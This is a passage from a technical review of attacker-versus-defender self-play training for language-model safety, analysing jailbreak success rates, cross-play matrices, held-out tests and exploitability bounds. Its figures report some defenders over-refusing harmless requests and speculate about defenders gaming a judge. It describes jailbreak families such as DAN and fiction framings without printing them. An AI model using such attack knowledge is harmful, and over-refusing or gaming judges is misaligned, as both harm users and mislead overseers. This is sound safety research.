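If one side gets far enough ahead, neither side learns much from the other, which researchers call disengagement. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) gives the example of simulated pursuers and evaders that evolve against each other. If the evaders discover a hiding strategy that defeats every pursuer, all evaders score 100% and all pursuers score 0%, however much their strategies differ. Selection then can't favor any individual over another within either population, so both drift at random until a pursuer happens to appear that can find the evaders.

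GRPO can stall in the same way, because a model learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards. When every attack fails, the defender still learns from harmless requests, so its defences could weaken without any attack revealing it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone first, because the defender dominates when both models start untrained. To measure the effect of this head start, they ran co-training three times with it and three times without it, for 300 steps each. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each set of three runs.

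| Measure | With attacker pre-training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 7.1 ± 1.5% |
| Failures on WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 32.1 ± 16.9% |
| Failures on DAN | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |
| Failures on WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 95.6 ± 1.8% | 96.9 ± 1.0% |

The defender did worse on all four safety tests without the pre-training, but the evidence is modest. The difference on HarmBench is about twice its standard error, and the other three are close to one standard error. All four tests also measure the same few defenders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate experiments.

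The ablation can't show whether pre-training helped by preventing a stall or by giving the defender a stronger opponent throughout. The fixed training budget may also have affected the result. Rewards in the main run took about 500 steps to settle, so a run that began with a weak attacker might have caught up with more training.

The training reward would have been a poor guide to which defender was better. When almost every attack fails, the defender's safety reward starts near its maximum. In the main run, the pre-trained attacker did well at first, so the defender's reward started low. A developer comparing early rewards would probably have preferred the set-up that produced the weaker defender.

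Bullwinkel and colleagues also point to a comparison between attackers of different sizes. A defender trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 31.7% for one trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker. But it also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8% compared with 95.6%. Its d′, which measures the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests separately from caution, was 2.02, compared with 2.18 for the defender trained with the smaller attacker. On WildJailbreak, the larger attacker seems to have made the defender more cautious without making it better at recognising harm. On HarmBench, failures fell from 8.1% to 4.7% with the larger attacker, while compliance on XSTest dropped only slightly, from 95.6% to 93.6%.

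### Cycling and forgetting

A defender can also lose defences it once had. Suppose the attacker uses one family of attacks until the defender learns to block it, then switches to a second. The reward no longer depends on how well the defender would handle the first family. Updates that improve the defence against the second family change the same weights and may damage the older defence. If they do, the attacker can return to the first family and succeed again, and the cycle can repeat.

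Cartlidge and Bullock simulated such a cycle with two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players. Each player had its own probabilities for the three moves, and the highest scorers reproduced with small mutations. A full cycle took about 45 generations. In generation 120, the best player in one population always chose paper. Its best players then turned to rock and scissors, and by about generation 165 the best player almost always chose paper again.

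The cycles became irregular when the players used more complex strategies that responded to an opponent's previous moves. In one stretch, a population that was losing with rock took 14 generations to discover scissors. Cartlidge and Bullock argue that irregular cycles are more common because useful innovations don't arrive at a constant rate. The same presumably applies to language models.

A full cycle requires the attacker to rediscover attacks it abandoned, but an attacker that has narrowed to one family of attacks rarely tries others. Forgetting without cycling may therefore be more common in attacker-defender training. The defender loses an old defence, but its reward stays high because the attacker never exploits the loss.

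### When attacker and defender share weights

In Self-RedTeam, one set of weights plays both roles, so an update that improves one role also changes the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker weaker. Let r be the defender's reward for one exchange. The combined update for both roles follows the average of

r × [∇ log p(answer | attack) − ∇ log p(attack)]

Here p(attack) is the probability that the model writes this attack, p(answer | attack) is the probability that it then gives this answer, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights to make the text more likely. La Malfa and colleagues distinguish two cases:

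- **The defender resists, so r is positive.** The update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. The researchers argue that the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles well, instead of discovering stronger attacks.
- **The attack succeeds, so r is negative.** The update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The researchers argue that these two changes collide in the shared weights and leave both roles worse off.

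The two cases are not enough to show that sharing weights is harmful. Separate models would face the same training pressures, because any attacker learns to drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work. With shared weights, however, updating one role also affects the other.

One can write the side effect down. Let g_D be the defender's part of the update, which comes from the answer, and g_A the attacker's part, which comes from the attack. If the model takes a small step of size η along both, the improvement in each role, with the other side's text held fixed, is approximately

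defence: η (‖g_D‖² + g_A · g_D)

attack: η (‖g_A‖² + g_A · g_D)

The squared terms are the improvements that separate models would make. The dot product g_A · g_D is positive if the two updates point in broadly similar directions and negative if they conflict. For example, if a model had only two weights, with g_D = (1, 0) and g_A = (−0.5, 1), the dot product would be −0.5. The defence would therefore improve by 0.5η instead of η, and the attack by 0.75η instead of 1.25η. If g_A were (0.5, 1), each role would gain an extra 0.5η from the other's update.

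La Malfa and colleagues use a similar first-order expansion, which also contains a dot product. But when the same weights are used for both roles, their two objectives, taken literally, are exact opposites, so the full gradients would always cancel. The argument works if each role's gradient includes only the part that comes from that role's own text, as in their formula for the combined update.

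The mathematics proves that the two roles affect each other whenever the dot product is not zero, but not that the dot product is usually negative or large enough to matter. The two roles have different instructions, so a large model might use mostly different internal features for them, which would keep the dot product small. The claim that training settles into a stagnant compromise is therefore a hypothesis.

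To avoid any conflict, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role. The table shows the share of attacks on which the resulting defenders and Self-RedTeam's failed.

| Model size and weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, shared | 15.6% | 88.5% | 60.3% |
| 3 billion, separate adapters | 8.8% | 72.1% | 32.0% |
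| 7 billion, shared | 15.6% | 72.6% | 42.3% |
| 7 billion, separate adapters | 15.6% | 75.6% | 38.3% |
| 14 billion, shared | 5.6% | 66.1% | 46.7% |
| 14 billion, separate adapters | 9.3% | 70.6% | 44.6% |

Separate adapters were much better at the smallest size, but not at the largest. This could be because larger models can keep the roles apart. It could also be because Self-RedTeam changes all the weights, which may damage a small model, whereas the adapters add at most a few per cent more weights. The 3-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter version scored 73.8%. Comparing one shared adapter with two separate ones would isolate the effect of sharing.

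### Checkpoint against checkpoint

In the simplest form of cross-play, researchers take the saved checkpoints from a single run, test every defender against every attacker, and put the results in a matrix. The numbers in this invented example are block rates.

| | Early attacker | Middle attacker | Late attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early defender | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Middle defender | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
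| Late defender | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The training curve contains only the diagonal, which rises from 0.60 to 0.80 to 0.90. Each column shows how the defender changed against a fixed attacker, and each row shows how the attacker changed against a fixed defender. Against the early attacker, the block rate rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.45, so the late defender has lost much of its skill against that attacker and is now worse than the early defender.

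Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who described the Red Queen problem in such simulations, introduced a version of this matrix in 1995. After a run, they matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of that generation and all earlier ones, and drew the results as a grid of grey squares. Regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands, and steady progress as a smooth gradient, because each individual beats its opponent's more distant ancestors by a wider margin.

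Real plots are harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 of them in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular pattern of blocks and lines that resembled tartan. None had the regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as a sign of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock ran a simulation in which players reproduced at random, regardless of their scores. The simulation also produced tartan, although neither population was adapting to the other.

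Cartlidge and Bullock also recommend looking at the strategies. In their irregular cycling simulation, whenever one population turned to rock, the other then turned to paper, while the random simulation had no such order. For language models, this would mean recording which attack families each attacker checkpoint uses and which each defender checkpoint blocks. If the attacker repeatedly returns to a family soon after the defender has stopped blocking it, the two sides are probably cycling.

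Wallace and colleagues tested attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints from across a controlled self-play run, in which the attacker tried to make the defender disobey higher-priority instructions. Later attackers succeeded more often than earlier ones against nearly all defender checkpoints, old and new. This shows little sign of cycling, which should have made some later attackers do worse against older defenders. Simple types of attack appeared early and more complex ones only later, which also suggests progress.

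This result concerns the attacker, while the evidence that the defender improved comes from separate held-out tests. Attackers can get better against every defender in the matrix whether the defenders improve, stay the same or get worse. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the defenders within each column, against the same attacker.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a frozen defender. These attackers were strong mainly against the defender they had trained with, although the paper gives no figures for this. In another experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks found for each one against the other eight. The successful attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to particular defenders.

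In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, attacks carried over better to models not used in training. Their 14-billion-parameter attacker, trained only against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests against that model with a single message and averaged 65.7% against three smaller models. In conversations of several turns, it succeeded on 91.0% against GPT-4.1 and averaged 85.5% against the others. These drops may understate how closely the attacker fitted GPT-4.1, because the other models may have been easier to attack.

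### Run against run

All checkpoints in a single run share a history. If no attacker in the run used a certain family of attacks, no cell of the matrix will show how the defenders handle it. A defender can therefore do well against every past version of its opponent and still fail against a new one. Attackers from separate runs are a harder test.

This test comes from research on game-playing agents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. The diagonal of the resulting matrix contains partners that learned together, and the other cells contain partners that had never met. The researchers call the dependence of one player's policy on its training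 partner joint-policy correlation, and measure it with the average proportional loss

R = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

where D̄ is the average score on the diagonal and Ō is the average elsewhere.

One of their games was laser tag, in which players see only part of a map and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together averaged 30.44 and other pairs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps the loss was 62.5% and 71.7%, even though the players' training differed only in the random seed. Training against a mixture of earlier policies reduced the loss to between 5.5% and 15.0%. In two other games, where players collected apples or walked to a destination, the loss was only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because the players didn't need to coordinate.

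Lanctot and colleagues add the two players' scores together in each cell. In a zero-sum game that total is always zero, so analyses of attacker-defender training should use only the defender's score, such as its block rate. Here is an invented example with three runs.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Defender 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
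| Defender 3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

On average, the defenders block 90% of attacks from their training partners and 63% of attacks from the other runs, a relative drop of 30%. The attack success rate changes proportionally more, rising from 10% to 37%.

Measuring how much the defenders learned also requires the untrained defender's score against the same three attackers. If that score is 0.60, training added 0.30 against the defender's own partner and only 0.03 against the others, so a tenth of the apparent improvement carries over. If it is 0.20, the gains are 0.70 and 0.43, and about three-fifths carries over. The proportional loss is 30% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over.

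In the full matrix, each attacker and each defender has the same weight in the diagonal average as in the off-diagonal average. If one run produced a stronger attacker, both averages fall by roughly the same amount. The gap between them therefore mostly measures how closely the partners fit each other, not how strong they are.

### The tournament between shared and separate weights

La Malfa and colleagues ran a smaller form of cross-play between their separate-adapter models and those of Self-RedTeam. Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests for the other system's defender of the same size, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender's answer gave substantial harmful help. They also tested both attackers against the original model that both systems started from. They report results for two model sizes.

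| Attacker and defender | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-adapter attacker, shared-weight defender | 17% | 18% |
| Shared-weight attacker, separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| Separate-adapter attacker, original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared-weight attacker, original model | 18% | 9% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive. But the rows differ in both attacker and defender, so the gap in success rates, 17% versus 6%, could mean that the first defender is weaker, the first attacker is stronger, or both.

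The last two rows help separate these explanations because both attackers face the same defender, the original model. The separate-adapter attacker succeeded about twice as often as the other attacker at the smaller size and more than twice as often at the larger one. It was clearly the stronger attacker, so it would have done better in the tournament even if the two defenders had been equally good.

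The odds of a successful attack (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) give a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the defenders. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the separate-adapter attacker's odds were 3.2 times as high in the tournament and 2.5 times as high against the original model. If a stronger attacker multiplies the odds by the same factor against every defender, the difference between the defenders accounts for only the remaining factor of 3.2 / 2.5, or about 1.3. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the figures are 3.4 and 3.2, which leaves a factor of about 1.1.

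These remainders are too small to mean much with 100 requests. If the shared-weight attacker had succeeded on two more requests at the smaller size, or one more at the larger, the estimated difference between the defenders would have disappeared. The tournament is good evidence that the separate-adapter attackers are stronger, but only weak evidence that the defenders differ. La Malfa and colleagues' benchmark results also show no consistent difference between the defenders at the larger size. At the smaller size, the benchmarks are much better evidence than the tournament that one defender is stronger.

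It is also unclear why the separate-adapter attackers were stronger. Their attacks were about four times as long as the shared-weight attacker's at the smaller size (233 tokens compared with 59) and nearly three times as long at the larger. La Malfa and colleagues consider length and varied wording the key factors. Separate adapters could produce either one by avoiding conflicting updates or by preserving more of the original model's writing ability.

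The tournament did not match each attacker against its own training partner, so one can't calculate a proportional loss or tell how closely the partners had adapted to each other.

Attacker strength and defender weakness are hard to separate because the two sides often develop together. A run with a weak attacker tends to produce a weak defender, which can still have a high block rate against that attacker. A full cross-play matrix reveals such a run because its attacker does badly against defenders from other runs, and its defender does badly against their attackers.

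### Runs that share data, judge and base model

A small proportional loss is evidence of real defensive skill only if the runs are different enough. Tava's three earlier runs used different random seeds and separately drawn training requests, but they started from the same two models and used the same public collections. In all three, the attackers shifted toward requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals. These made up 7 to 8% of attacks in the first three updates of each run, but 74%, 62% and 41% in the last three updates of the respective runs. A defender that had learned to block little besides these requests could therefore do well in cross-play between such runs, especially against the attackers that used this framing most.

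Using the same judge in training and cross-play creates a similar problem. A defender that has learned to write harmful answers that the judge labels safe will score well against attackers from every run. La Malfa and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-5.4 as the tournament judge instead of WildGuard, which had set the rewards in training. But the two systems in the tournament still shared their original models, their source of seed requests and much of their code.

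Using runs with different base models and seed requests would make cross-play more demanding, but the results would be harder to interpret. A defender might do worse against an outside attacker because that attacker is stronger, rather than because the defender had adapted to its own partner. Testing the untrained defender against the same attackers helps distinguish these explanations by showing how hard each attacker is to resist without training.

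## Testing on attacks the defender never met

Even cross-play can miss a weakness if the attackers from all the runs are too similar. Researchers therefore also test defenders on held-out attacks, which they keep out of training. These tests reveal more when the attacks differ more from the ones the defender trained on.

### From new samples to human attacks

The table orders held-out tests roughly by their distance from training.

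| Held-out test | What differs from training | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from the training attacker | The exact text | The defender did not just memorise particular attacks |
| New requests, same attacker | The harm requested | The defence is not tied to particular requests |
| Stronger attacks, same attacker | How well-made the attacks are | The defender copes with better versions of familiar attacks |
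| New attack families | The kind of deception | The defence covers strategies that the training attacker did not use |
| New task domains | The job, the tools and the material the agent reads | The defence is not tied to one setting |
| Attacks written by people | The author | The defence does not depend on habits that model-written attacks share |

The first three tests take their attacks from the training attacker, so they can't detect that its range of attacks has narrowed. In the invented example with three attack families, fresh attacks from the late attacker would all belong to family 1, so the late defender would score about 90% and its weakness against family 3 would stay hidden.

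Still, a score that has guided dozens of choices is no longer a fair test, even if none of its questions were in the training data. In Skye and Eam (2026), *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, an AI agent retrained a small model whose refusal behaviour had been removed. The agent could check its attempts as often as it liked on 338 questions, while 337 others from the same two benchmarks stayed hidden until it had chosen a final version. On the hidden questions, harmful help fell from 470 of 663 judgments to 1, but the final version refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, or 7.2%. The experiment's rules excluded any version that raised such refusals by more than five percentage points, and this one had passed that check on the visible questions.

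*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence on new attack families. The defence adjusts the strength of a few attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. One version, trained on plain harmful requests without any jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. A version also trained on human-written jailbreak templates and on attack strings found by an optimisation algorithm rejected 96.6%. A version trained only on the templates rejected 98.3%, and one trained only on the strings rejected 97.2%. A defence trained on a narrow set of prompts can therefore still stop other kinds of attack. But every version scored above 96%, so the test attacks may also be too easy to show a difference.

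A test that differs greatly from the training attacks may still be easy. For example, a crude attack from a new source may be easier to block than a polished one from the training attacker. Many tests also change several things at once. The DAN jailbreaks, which tell a model to act as a character without rules, differ from most training attacks in author, age and strategy, and any of these differences could explain a poor score.

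### Static attacks compared with self-play

The 14-billion-parameter defender that Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed collection is the clearest case of a high training score with much weaker results elsewhere. It was almost perfectly harmless in training, but about half of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against it. The table shows attack success rates for five versions of the model on four benchmarks, all of which use disguised harmful requests.

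| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| Fixed collection | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Fixed collection, extra fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Self-play, extra fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The extra fine-tuning mixes in 30,000 ordinary prompts, paired with the original model's answers, to keep the defender useful. It cuts self-play's lead on WildJailbreak from 24 percentage points to 13 and removes its lead on DAN.

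The fixed-collection defender may have had weaker results because, unlike the self-play defender, it hadn't practised against the disguised requests used in the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute the results to overfitting, but their appendix suggests this simpler explanation. The fixed-collection defender seems to have trained on WildJailbreak's plain harmful requests exactly as written, while in self-play the attacker rewrote half of the prompts. The untrained model already handled plain requests well, giving harmful answers to only 2.2% of those in WildGuardTest and 5.6% of those in HarmBench. If WildJailbreak's plain requests are about as easy, the fixed-collection defender began training close to a perfect score.

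On this reading, the training score was accurate but measured an easy task. The defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak still fell by 23 percentage points without any practice on disguised requests, so some of what it learned carried over. The experiment can't show how much of self-play's further gain came from an attacker that adapts, how much from seeing disguised requests at all, and how much from the 50% more training samples the defender received.

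The WildJailbreak test is fairly close to what both defenders saw in training, because its plain requests were used for training and its disguised requests for testing. DAN is less similar to the training data, and self-play's advantage on it is much less consistent. The next table shows attack success rates for the versions with extra fine-tuning of all five models that Liu and colleagues trained.

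| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed collection | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed collection | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion, refusals removed beforehand | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

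With the extra fine-tuning, self-play does better on WildJailbreak for every model, but on DAN only for the last one. Without it, self-play leads on WildJailbreak by 16 to 28 points. On DAN, it leads by 6 to 8 points for the three Qwen models, trails by about 5 points for the ordinary Llama model, and roughly ties for the other Llama model. Self-play clearly helps against disguised versions of requests like those in training, but whether it helps against older jailbreaks of a different style depends on the base model and the rest of the training recipe.

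The fine-tuning itself raised the 7-billion-parameter self-play defender's failure rate on DAN from 5.8% to 22.2%, although the added examples contained no attacks. Changes to a defender's training that are unrelated to its opponent can therefore alter its held-out results as much as the opponent does.

### Keeping the attacker but freezing it

Paulus and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of an adapting attacker. In one version of AdvGame, they trained the attacker only to write in the correct format, not to succeed more often. The defender in this version therefore still trained on freshly rewritten requests, as did the defender facing an adapting attacker. The table shows attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

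| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Attacker also learns to succeed | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training the defender against a fixed attacker produced most of the improvement, 53 of the 61 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 21 of the 26 on DAN. Training the attacker as well roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by about a third. These additional gains of 8 and 5 points could partly be chance, because when Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their own co-training three times, the standard deviation between runs was 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN.

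The defender trained against the fixed attacker also had a lower safety reward during training, so here the reward and the held-out tests favoured the same version. They favoured different versions when Paulus and colleagues replaced the judge that compared two answers with one that scored each answer separately. The reward curves looked better with the new judge, but 30.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting defender, up from 8.5%, and its DAN failures doubled to 20.7%. The two sets of curves weren't comparable because they came from different judges, and relying on them alone would have meant choosing the worse defender.

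In their controlled experiment on higher-priority instructions, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play, where the attacker learns too, with two kinds of frozen attacker. One followed a prompt, and the other could also test drafts on the defender and revise them. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

The choice of tests may have helped the defender that had practised against a trained attacker. The paper's benchmarks for this kind of attack are five categories of GPT-Red's own attacks and one external set, Tensor Trust, which came from an online game. If the experiment used the same benchmarks, most of the test attacks also came from a trained attacker.

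### Why results on DAN lag behind

A defender can do well on several held-out benchmarks and poorly on another. The table gives attack success rates before and after training for three co-trained defenders, using each paper's own measurements. AdvGRPO is from Bullwinkel and colleagues, here with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, and AdvGame is from Paulus and colleagues.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN |
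|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, Qwen 7B | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| AdvGame, Llama 8B | 25.0% → 7.4% | 58.6% → 6.4% | 29.7% → 2.1% | 49.3% → 42.0% |

AdvGRPO cut failures by at least three-quarters on every benchmark except DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow framings caused this gap, but they did not test this, and their WildJailbreak results complicate the explanation. Failures on WildJailbreak fell by 75%, even though its attacks use many tactics that its makers collected from real conversations with chatbots, and AdvGRPO's harmful training requests came from a different dataset, AdvBench. If training against narrow framings were the whole problem, the defender might have done poorly there too. The results may differ because WildJailbreak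 contains many fictional and professional framings like the attacker's, while DAN's characters without rules resemble those framings less.

A stronger attacker did not solve the problem either. The defender trained with the 14-billion-parameter attacker did much better on WildJailbreak than the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter attacker, but their failure rates on DAN were similar (24.0% and 25.7%), and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The larger attacker may have just become better at the same few strategies.

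AdvGame's result with Llama is evidence that it has not solved the problem, despite its much better result with Qwen. The Llama defender's failures fell by 89% on WildJailbreak but by only 15% on DAN. It also refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, so some of its improvement there probably came from caution. Paulus and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with Self-RedTeam, which did worse than AdvGame on WildJailbreak (11.5%) but better on DAN (32.3%). The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on the choice of held-out benchmark.

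The lag on DAN is not specific to AdvGRPO, and it appeared with only one of the two base models trained by the same method. One AdvGame attacker may have produced a narrower range of attacks than the other, or untrained Llama may have a weakness to this kind of prompt that is harder to remove. Researchers could test this by sorting the saved training attacks and the benchmark's prompts into the same families. If narrowing is the cause, failures should cluster in families that were rare or missing in training.

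### What OpenAI held out from GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues used several kinds of held-out test for GPT-5.6, which trained on stored attacks from GPT-Red. To test it on stronger attacks, they ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks against a defender several times, trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded less often, and kept the other half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each training domain, such as web search or calls to external software. They left agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs programs, out of this training entirely.

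By the end of training, GPT-5.6's robustness was above 50% on each of these tests, with a high of 89%. Some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which can keep any model below 100%. But a model that fails on more than a tenth of strong attacks, and perhaps on nearly half in the hardest category, is still quite vulnerable to an adversary who can reproduce such attacks.

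These tests are good evidence that the defence still works against stronger attacks and in new domains. They are weaker evidence about families of attack that GPT-Red never found, because GPT-Red wrote the attacks in every test.

One test uses attacks that people wrote against tool-using agents in a public competition in late 2025. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after human review found that the grader had misjudged the one apparent success. It did better against these attacks than against GPT-Red's strongest ones, even though human attacks are further from the training data, probably because the human attacks were weaker. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 considerably more often than the human participants had.

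GPT-5.6 also had a robustness of 95.9% against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had discovered such attacks during its training, so GPT-5.6 had probably practised against them. The large improvement shows that developers can repair a known weakness, but it doesn't show that the repair extends to unknown ones.

The comparison with GPT-5.1 also can't separate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks from everything else that changed between the two models. A better baseline would be a version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 on the held-out domains would show how much of the robustness there came from training on attacks in other domains.

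### Old attacks and leaked benchmarks

A stored attack can't adapt to a new defender, and its success rate depends on the model it is used against. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models as on the later ones. As models improve, a fixed set of attacks becomes an easier test, and eventually most defenders pass it.

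Liu and colleagues use a stored set of 1,500 HarmBench attacks, 100 from each of 15 methods. The attacks were prepared against 22 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, and ten of the methods tailor each attack to a particular model. An attack tuned to Vicuna may fail on Qwen simply because Qwen is a different model. Before defender training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted 87% of the set, which left little room for improvement. When Paulus and colleagues ran three attack methods directly against their defenders, the attacks generally succeeded more often than the stored prompts did.

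A defender can also get a perfect score on a small test set and still fail on some similar attacks. If it fails on a share p of attacks like those in the test, its chance of resisting n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. A defender that fails on 1% of such attacks therefore has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of a perfect score on 300 of them. An adversary could exploit even that failure rate by trying many more than a hundred attacks. The formula also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an adversary has good reason to try different ones.

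Public benchmarks can also leak into training. The DAN prompts circulated online, so later models may have learned from text that contains them or from safety data built to block them. The defender could then recognise a famous attack without being able to resist unfamiliar ones.

A subtler leak can occur when development and test prompts come from the same collection. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame on WildJailbreak's plain requests and used 256 of its disguised harmful requests to monitor progress. Even if the final test used different prompts, AdvGame's 8.5% on WildJailbreak comes from a test closer to its development data than AdvGRPO's 21.2% does. Skye and Eam recommend testing on unseen families of scenarios, among other checks, to distinguish real safety improvements from those that only exploit the score.

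### One defender, three scores

Scores for the same defender can differ greatly between papers. Three groups tested the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model on WildJailbreak and found attack success rates of 41.1%, 48.9% and 72.6%. Their scores for the untrained model help explain these differences.

| Tested by | WildJailbreak, untrained | WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam | DAN, untrained | DAN, Self-RedTeam |
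|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 61.3% | 42.3% |

The difference between the first two scores on WildJailbreak probably comes mainly from the judge. Paulus and colleagues replaced the usual classifier with GPT-4o and asked it whether an answer was harmful, not whether the model had refused. An answer that neither refuses nor gives any real help counts as a failure by the refusal standard but not by the harm standard. Switching to the harm standard would therefore lower the scores of both trained and untrained models, as happened here. Self-RedTeam reduced failures by 41% in one paper and 43% in the other, so the two groups found nearly the same benefit.

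The judge is a less likely explanation for the score of 72.6%, because La Malfa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found similar rates for the untrained model but very different ones after training. Liu and colleagues let their model reason before answering, as it had in training, and judged only the final answer. La Malfa and colleagues used the standard prompts and settings of the public test suite. If those prompts did not trigger the reasoning, the defender may have lost part of its defence. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it can't explain all the differences between the two sets of results, because on DAN even the untrained model's rates differ by 22 points.

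The groups may also have tested different checkpoints. Liu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter version without the extra fine-tuning, and it failed on only 31.8% of WildJailbreak attacks. When the version with the extra fine-tuning was trained again, it failed on 48.4%, almost the same as the first time, so chance differences between training runs are probably not the main reason the groups' results differ.

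Self-play reduced failures on DAN by 43% in tests by Liu and colleagues and by 31% in tests by La Malfa and colleagues, but Paulus and colleagues found no change.

Copying scores from one paper into another can therefore be misleading. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame results from Paulus and colleagues but measured the untrained model and their own defenders with other classifiers. In their table, Self-RedTeam fails on 16.8% of HarmBench attacks and the untrained model on 18.8%, so self-play appears to have achieved almost nothing. But Paulus and colleagues measured a 31.6% failure rate for the untrained model, which means self-play had nearly halved the failures. AdvGRPO and AdvGame both fail on 4.7% of HarmBench attacks, but for the same reason this is not evidence that they are equally good. The difference on DAN, 24.0% against 10.3%, is somewhat more trustworthy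 because the two papers' scores for the untrained model are close, but a reliable comparison would require testing both defenders with the same prompts and judge.

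## Training a new attacker against the finished defender

A real adversary can probe the finished model and build on whatever works, which even a carefully chosen set of stored attacks can't do. To imitate this, researchers freeze the defender's weights and train a new attacker against it. This test comes closest to measuring exploitability, which depends on how well the defender does against the attacker most effective against it.

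### Why the result is only a lower bound

In co-training, the best attack changes whenever the defender does. *Approximate exploitability* points out that a frozen defender is a fixed environment, so finding the best attack against it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner.

A new attacker also starts without the old attacker's learned preference for certain attacks. In the invented example with three attack families, a new attacker that starts by using all three equally could soon settle on family 3, which succeeds 70% of the time but which the old attacker had abandoned.

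Let B be the attacker that this training produces. The best response does at least as well as B, so

v − S(D, B) ≤ e(D)

Suppose the defender gets a reward of 1 for blocking an attack and 0 when the attack succeeds, and some defender could block every attack. Then v is 1, and the left side is B's success rate. If B succeeds 70% of the time, the defender's exploitability is at least 0.70. A 2% success rate shows only that exploitability is at least 0.02. It could still be 0.70 if training missed an attack that succeeds 70% of the time.

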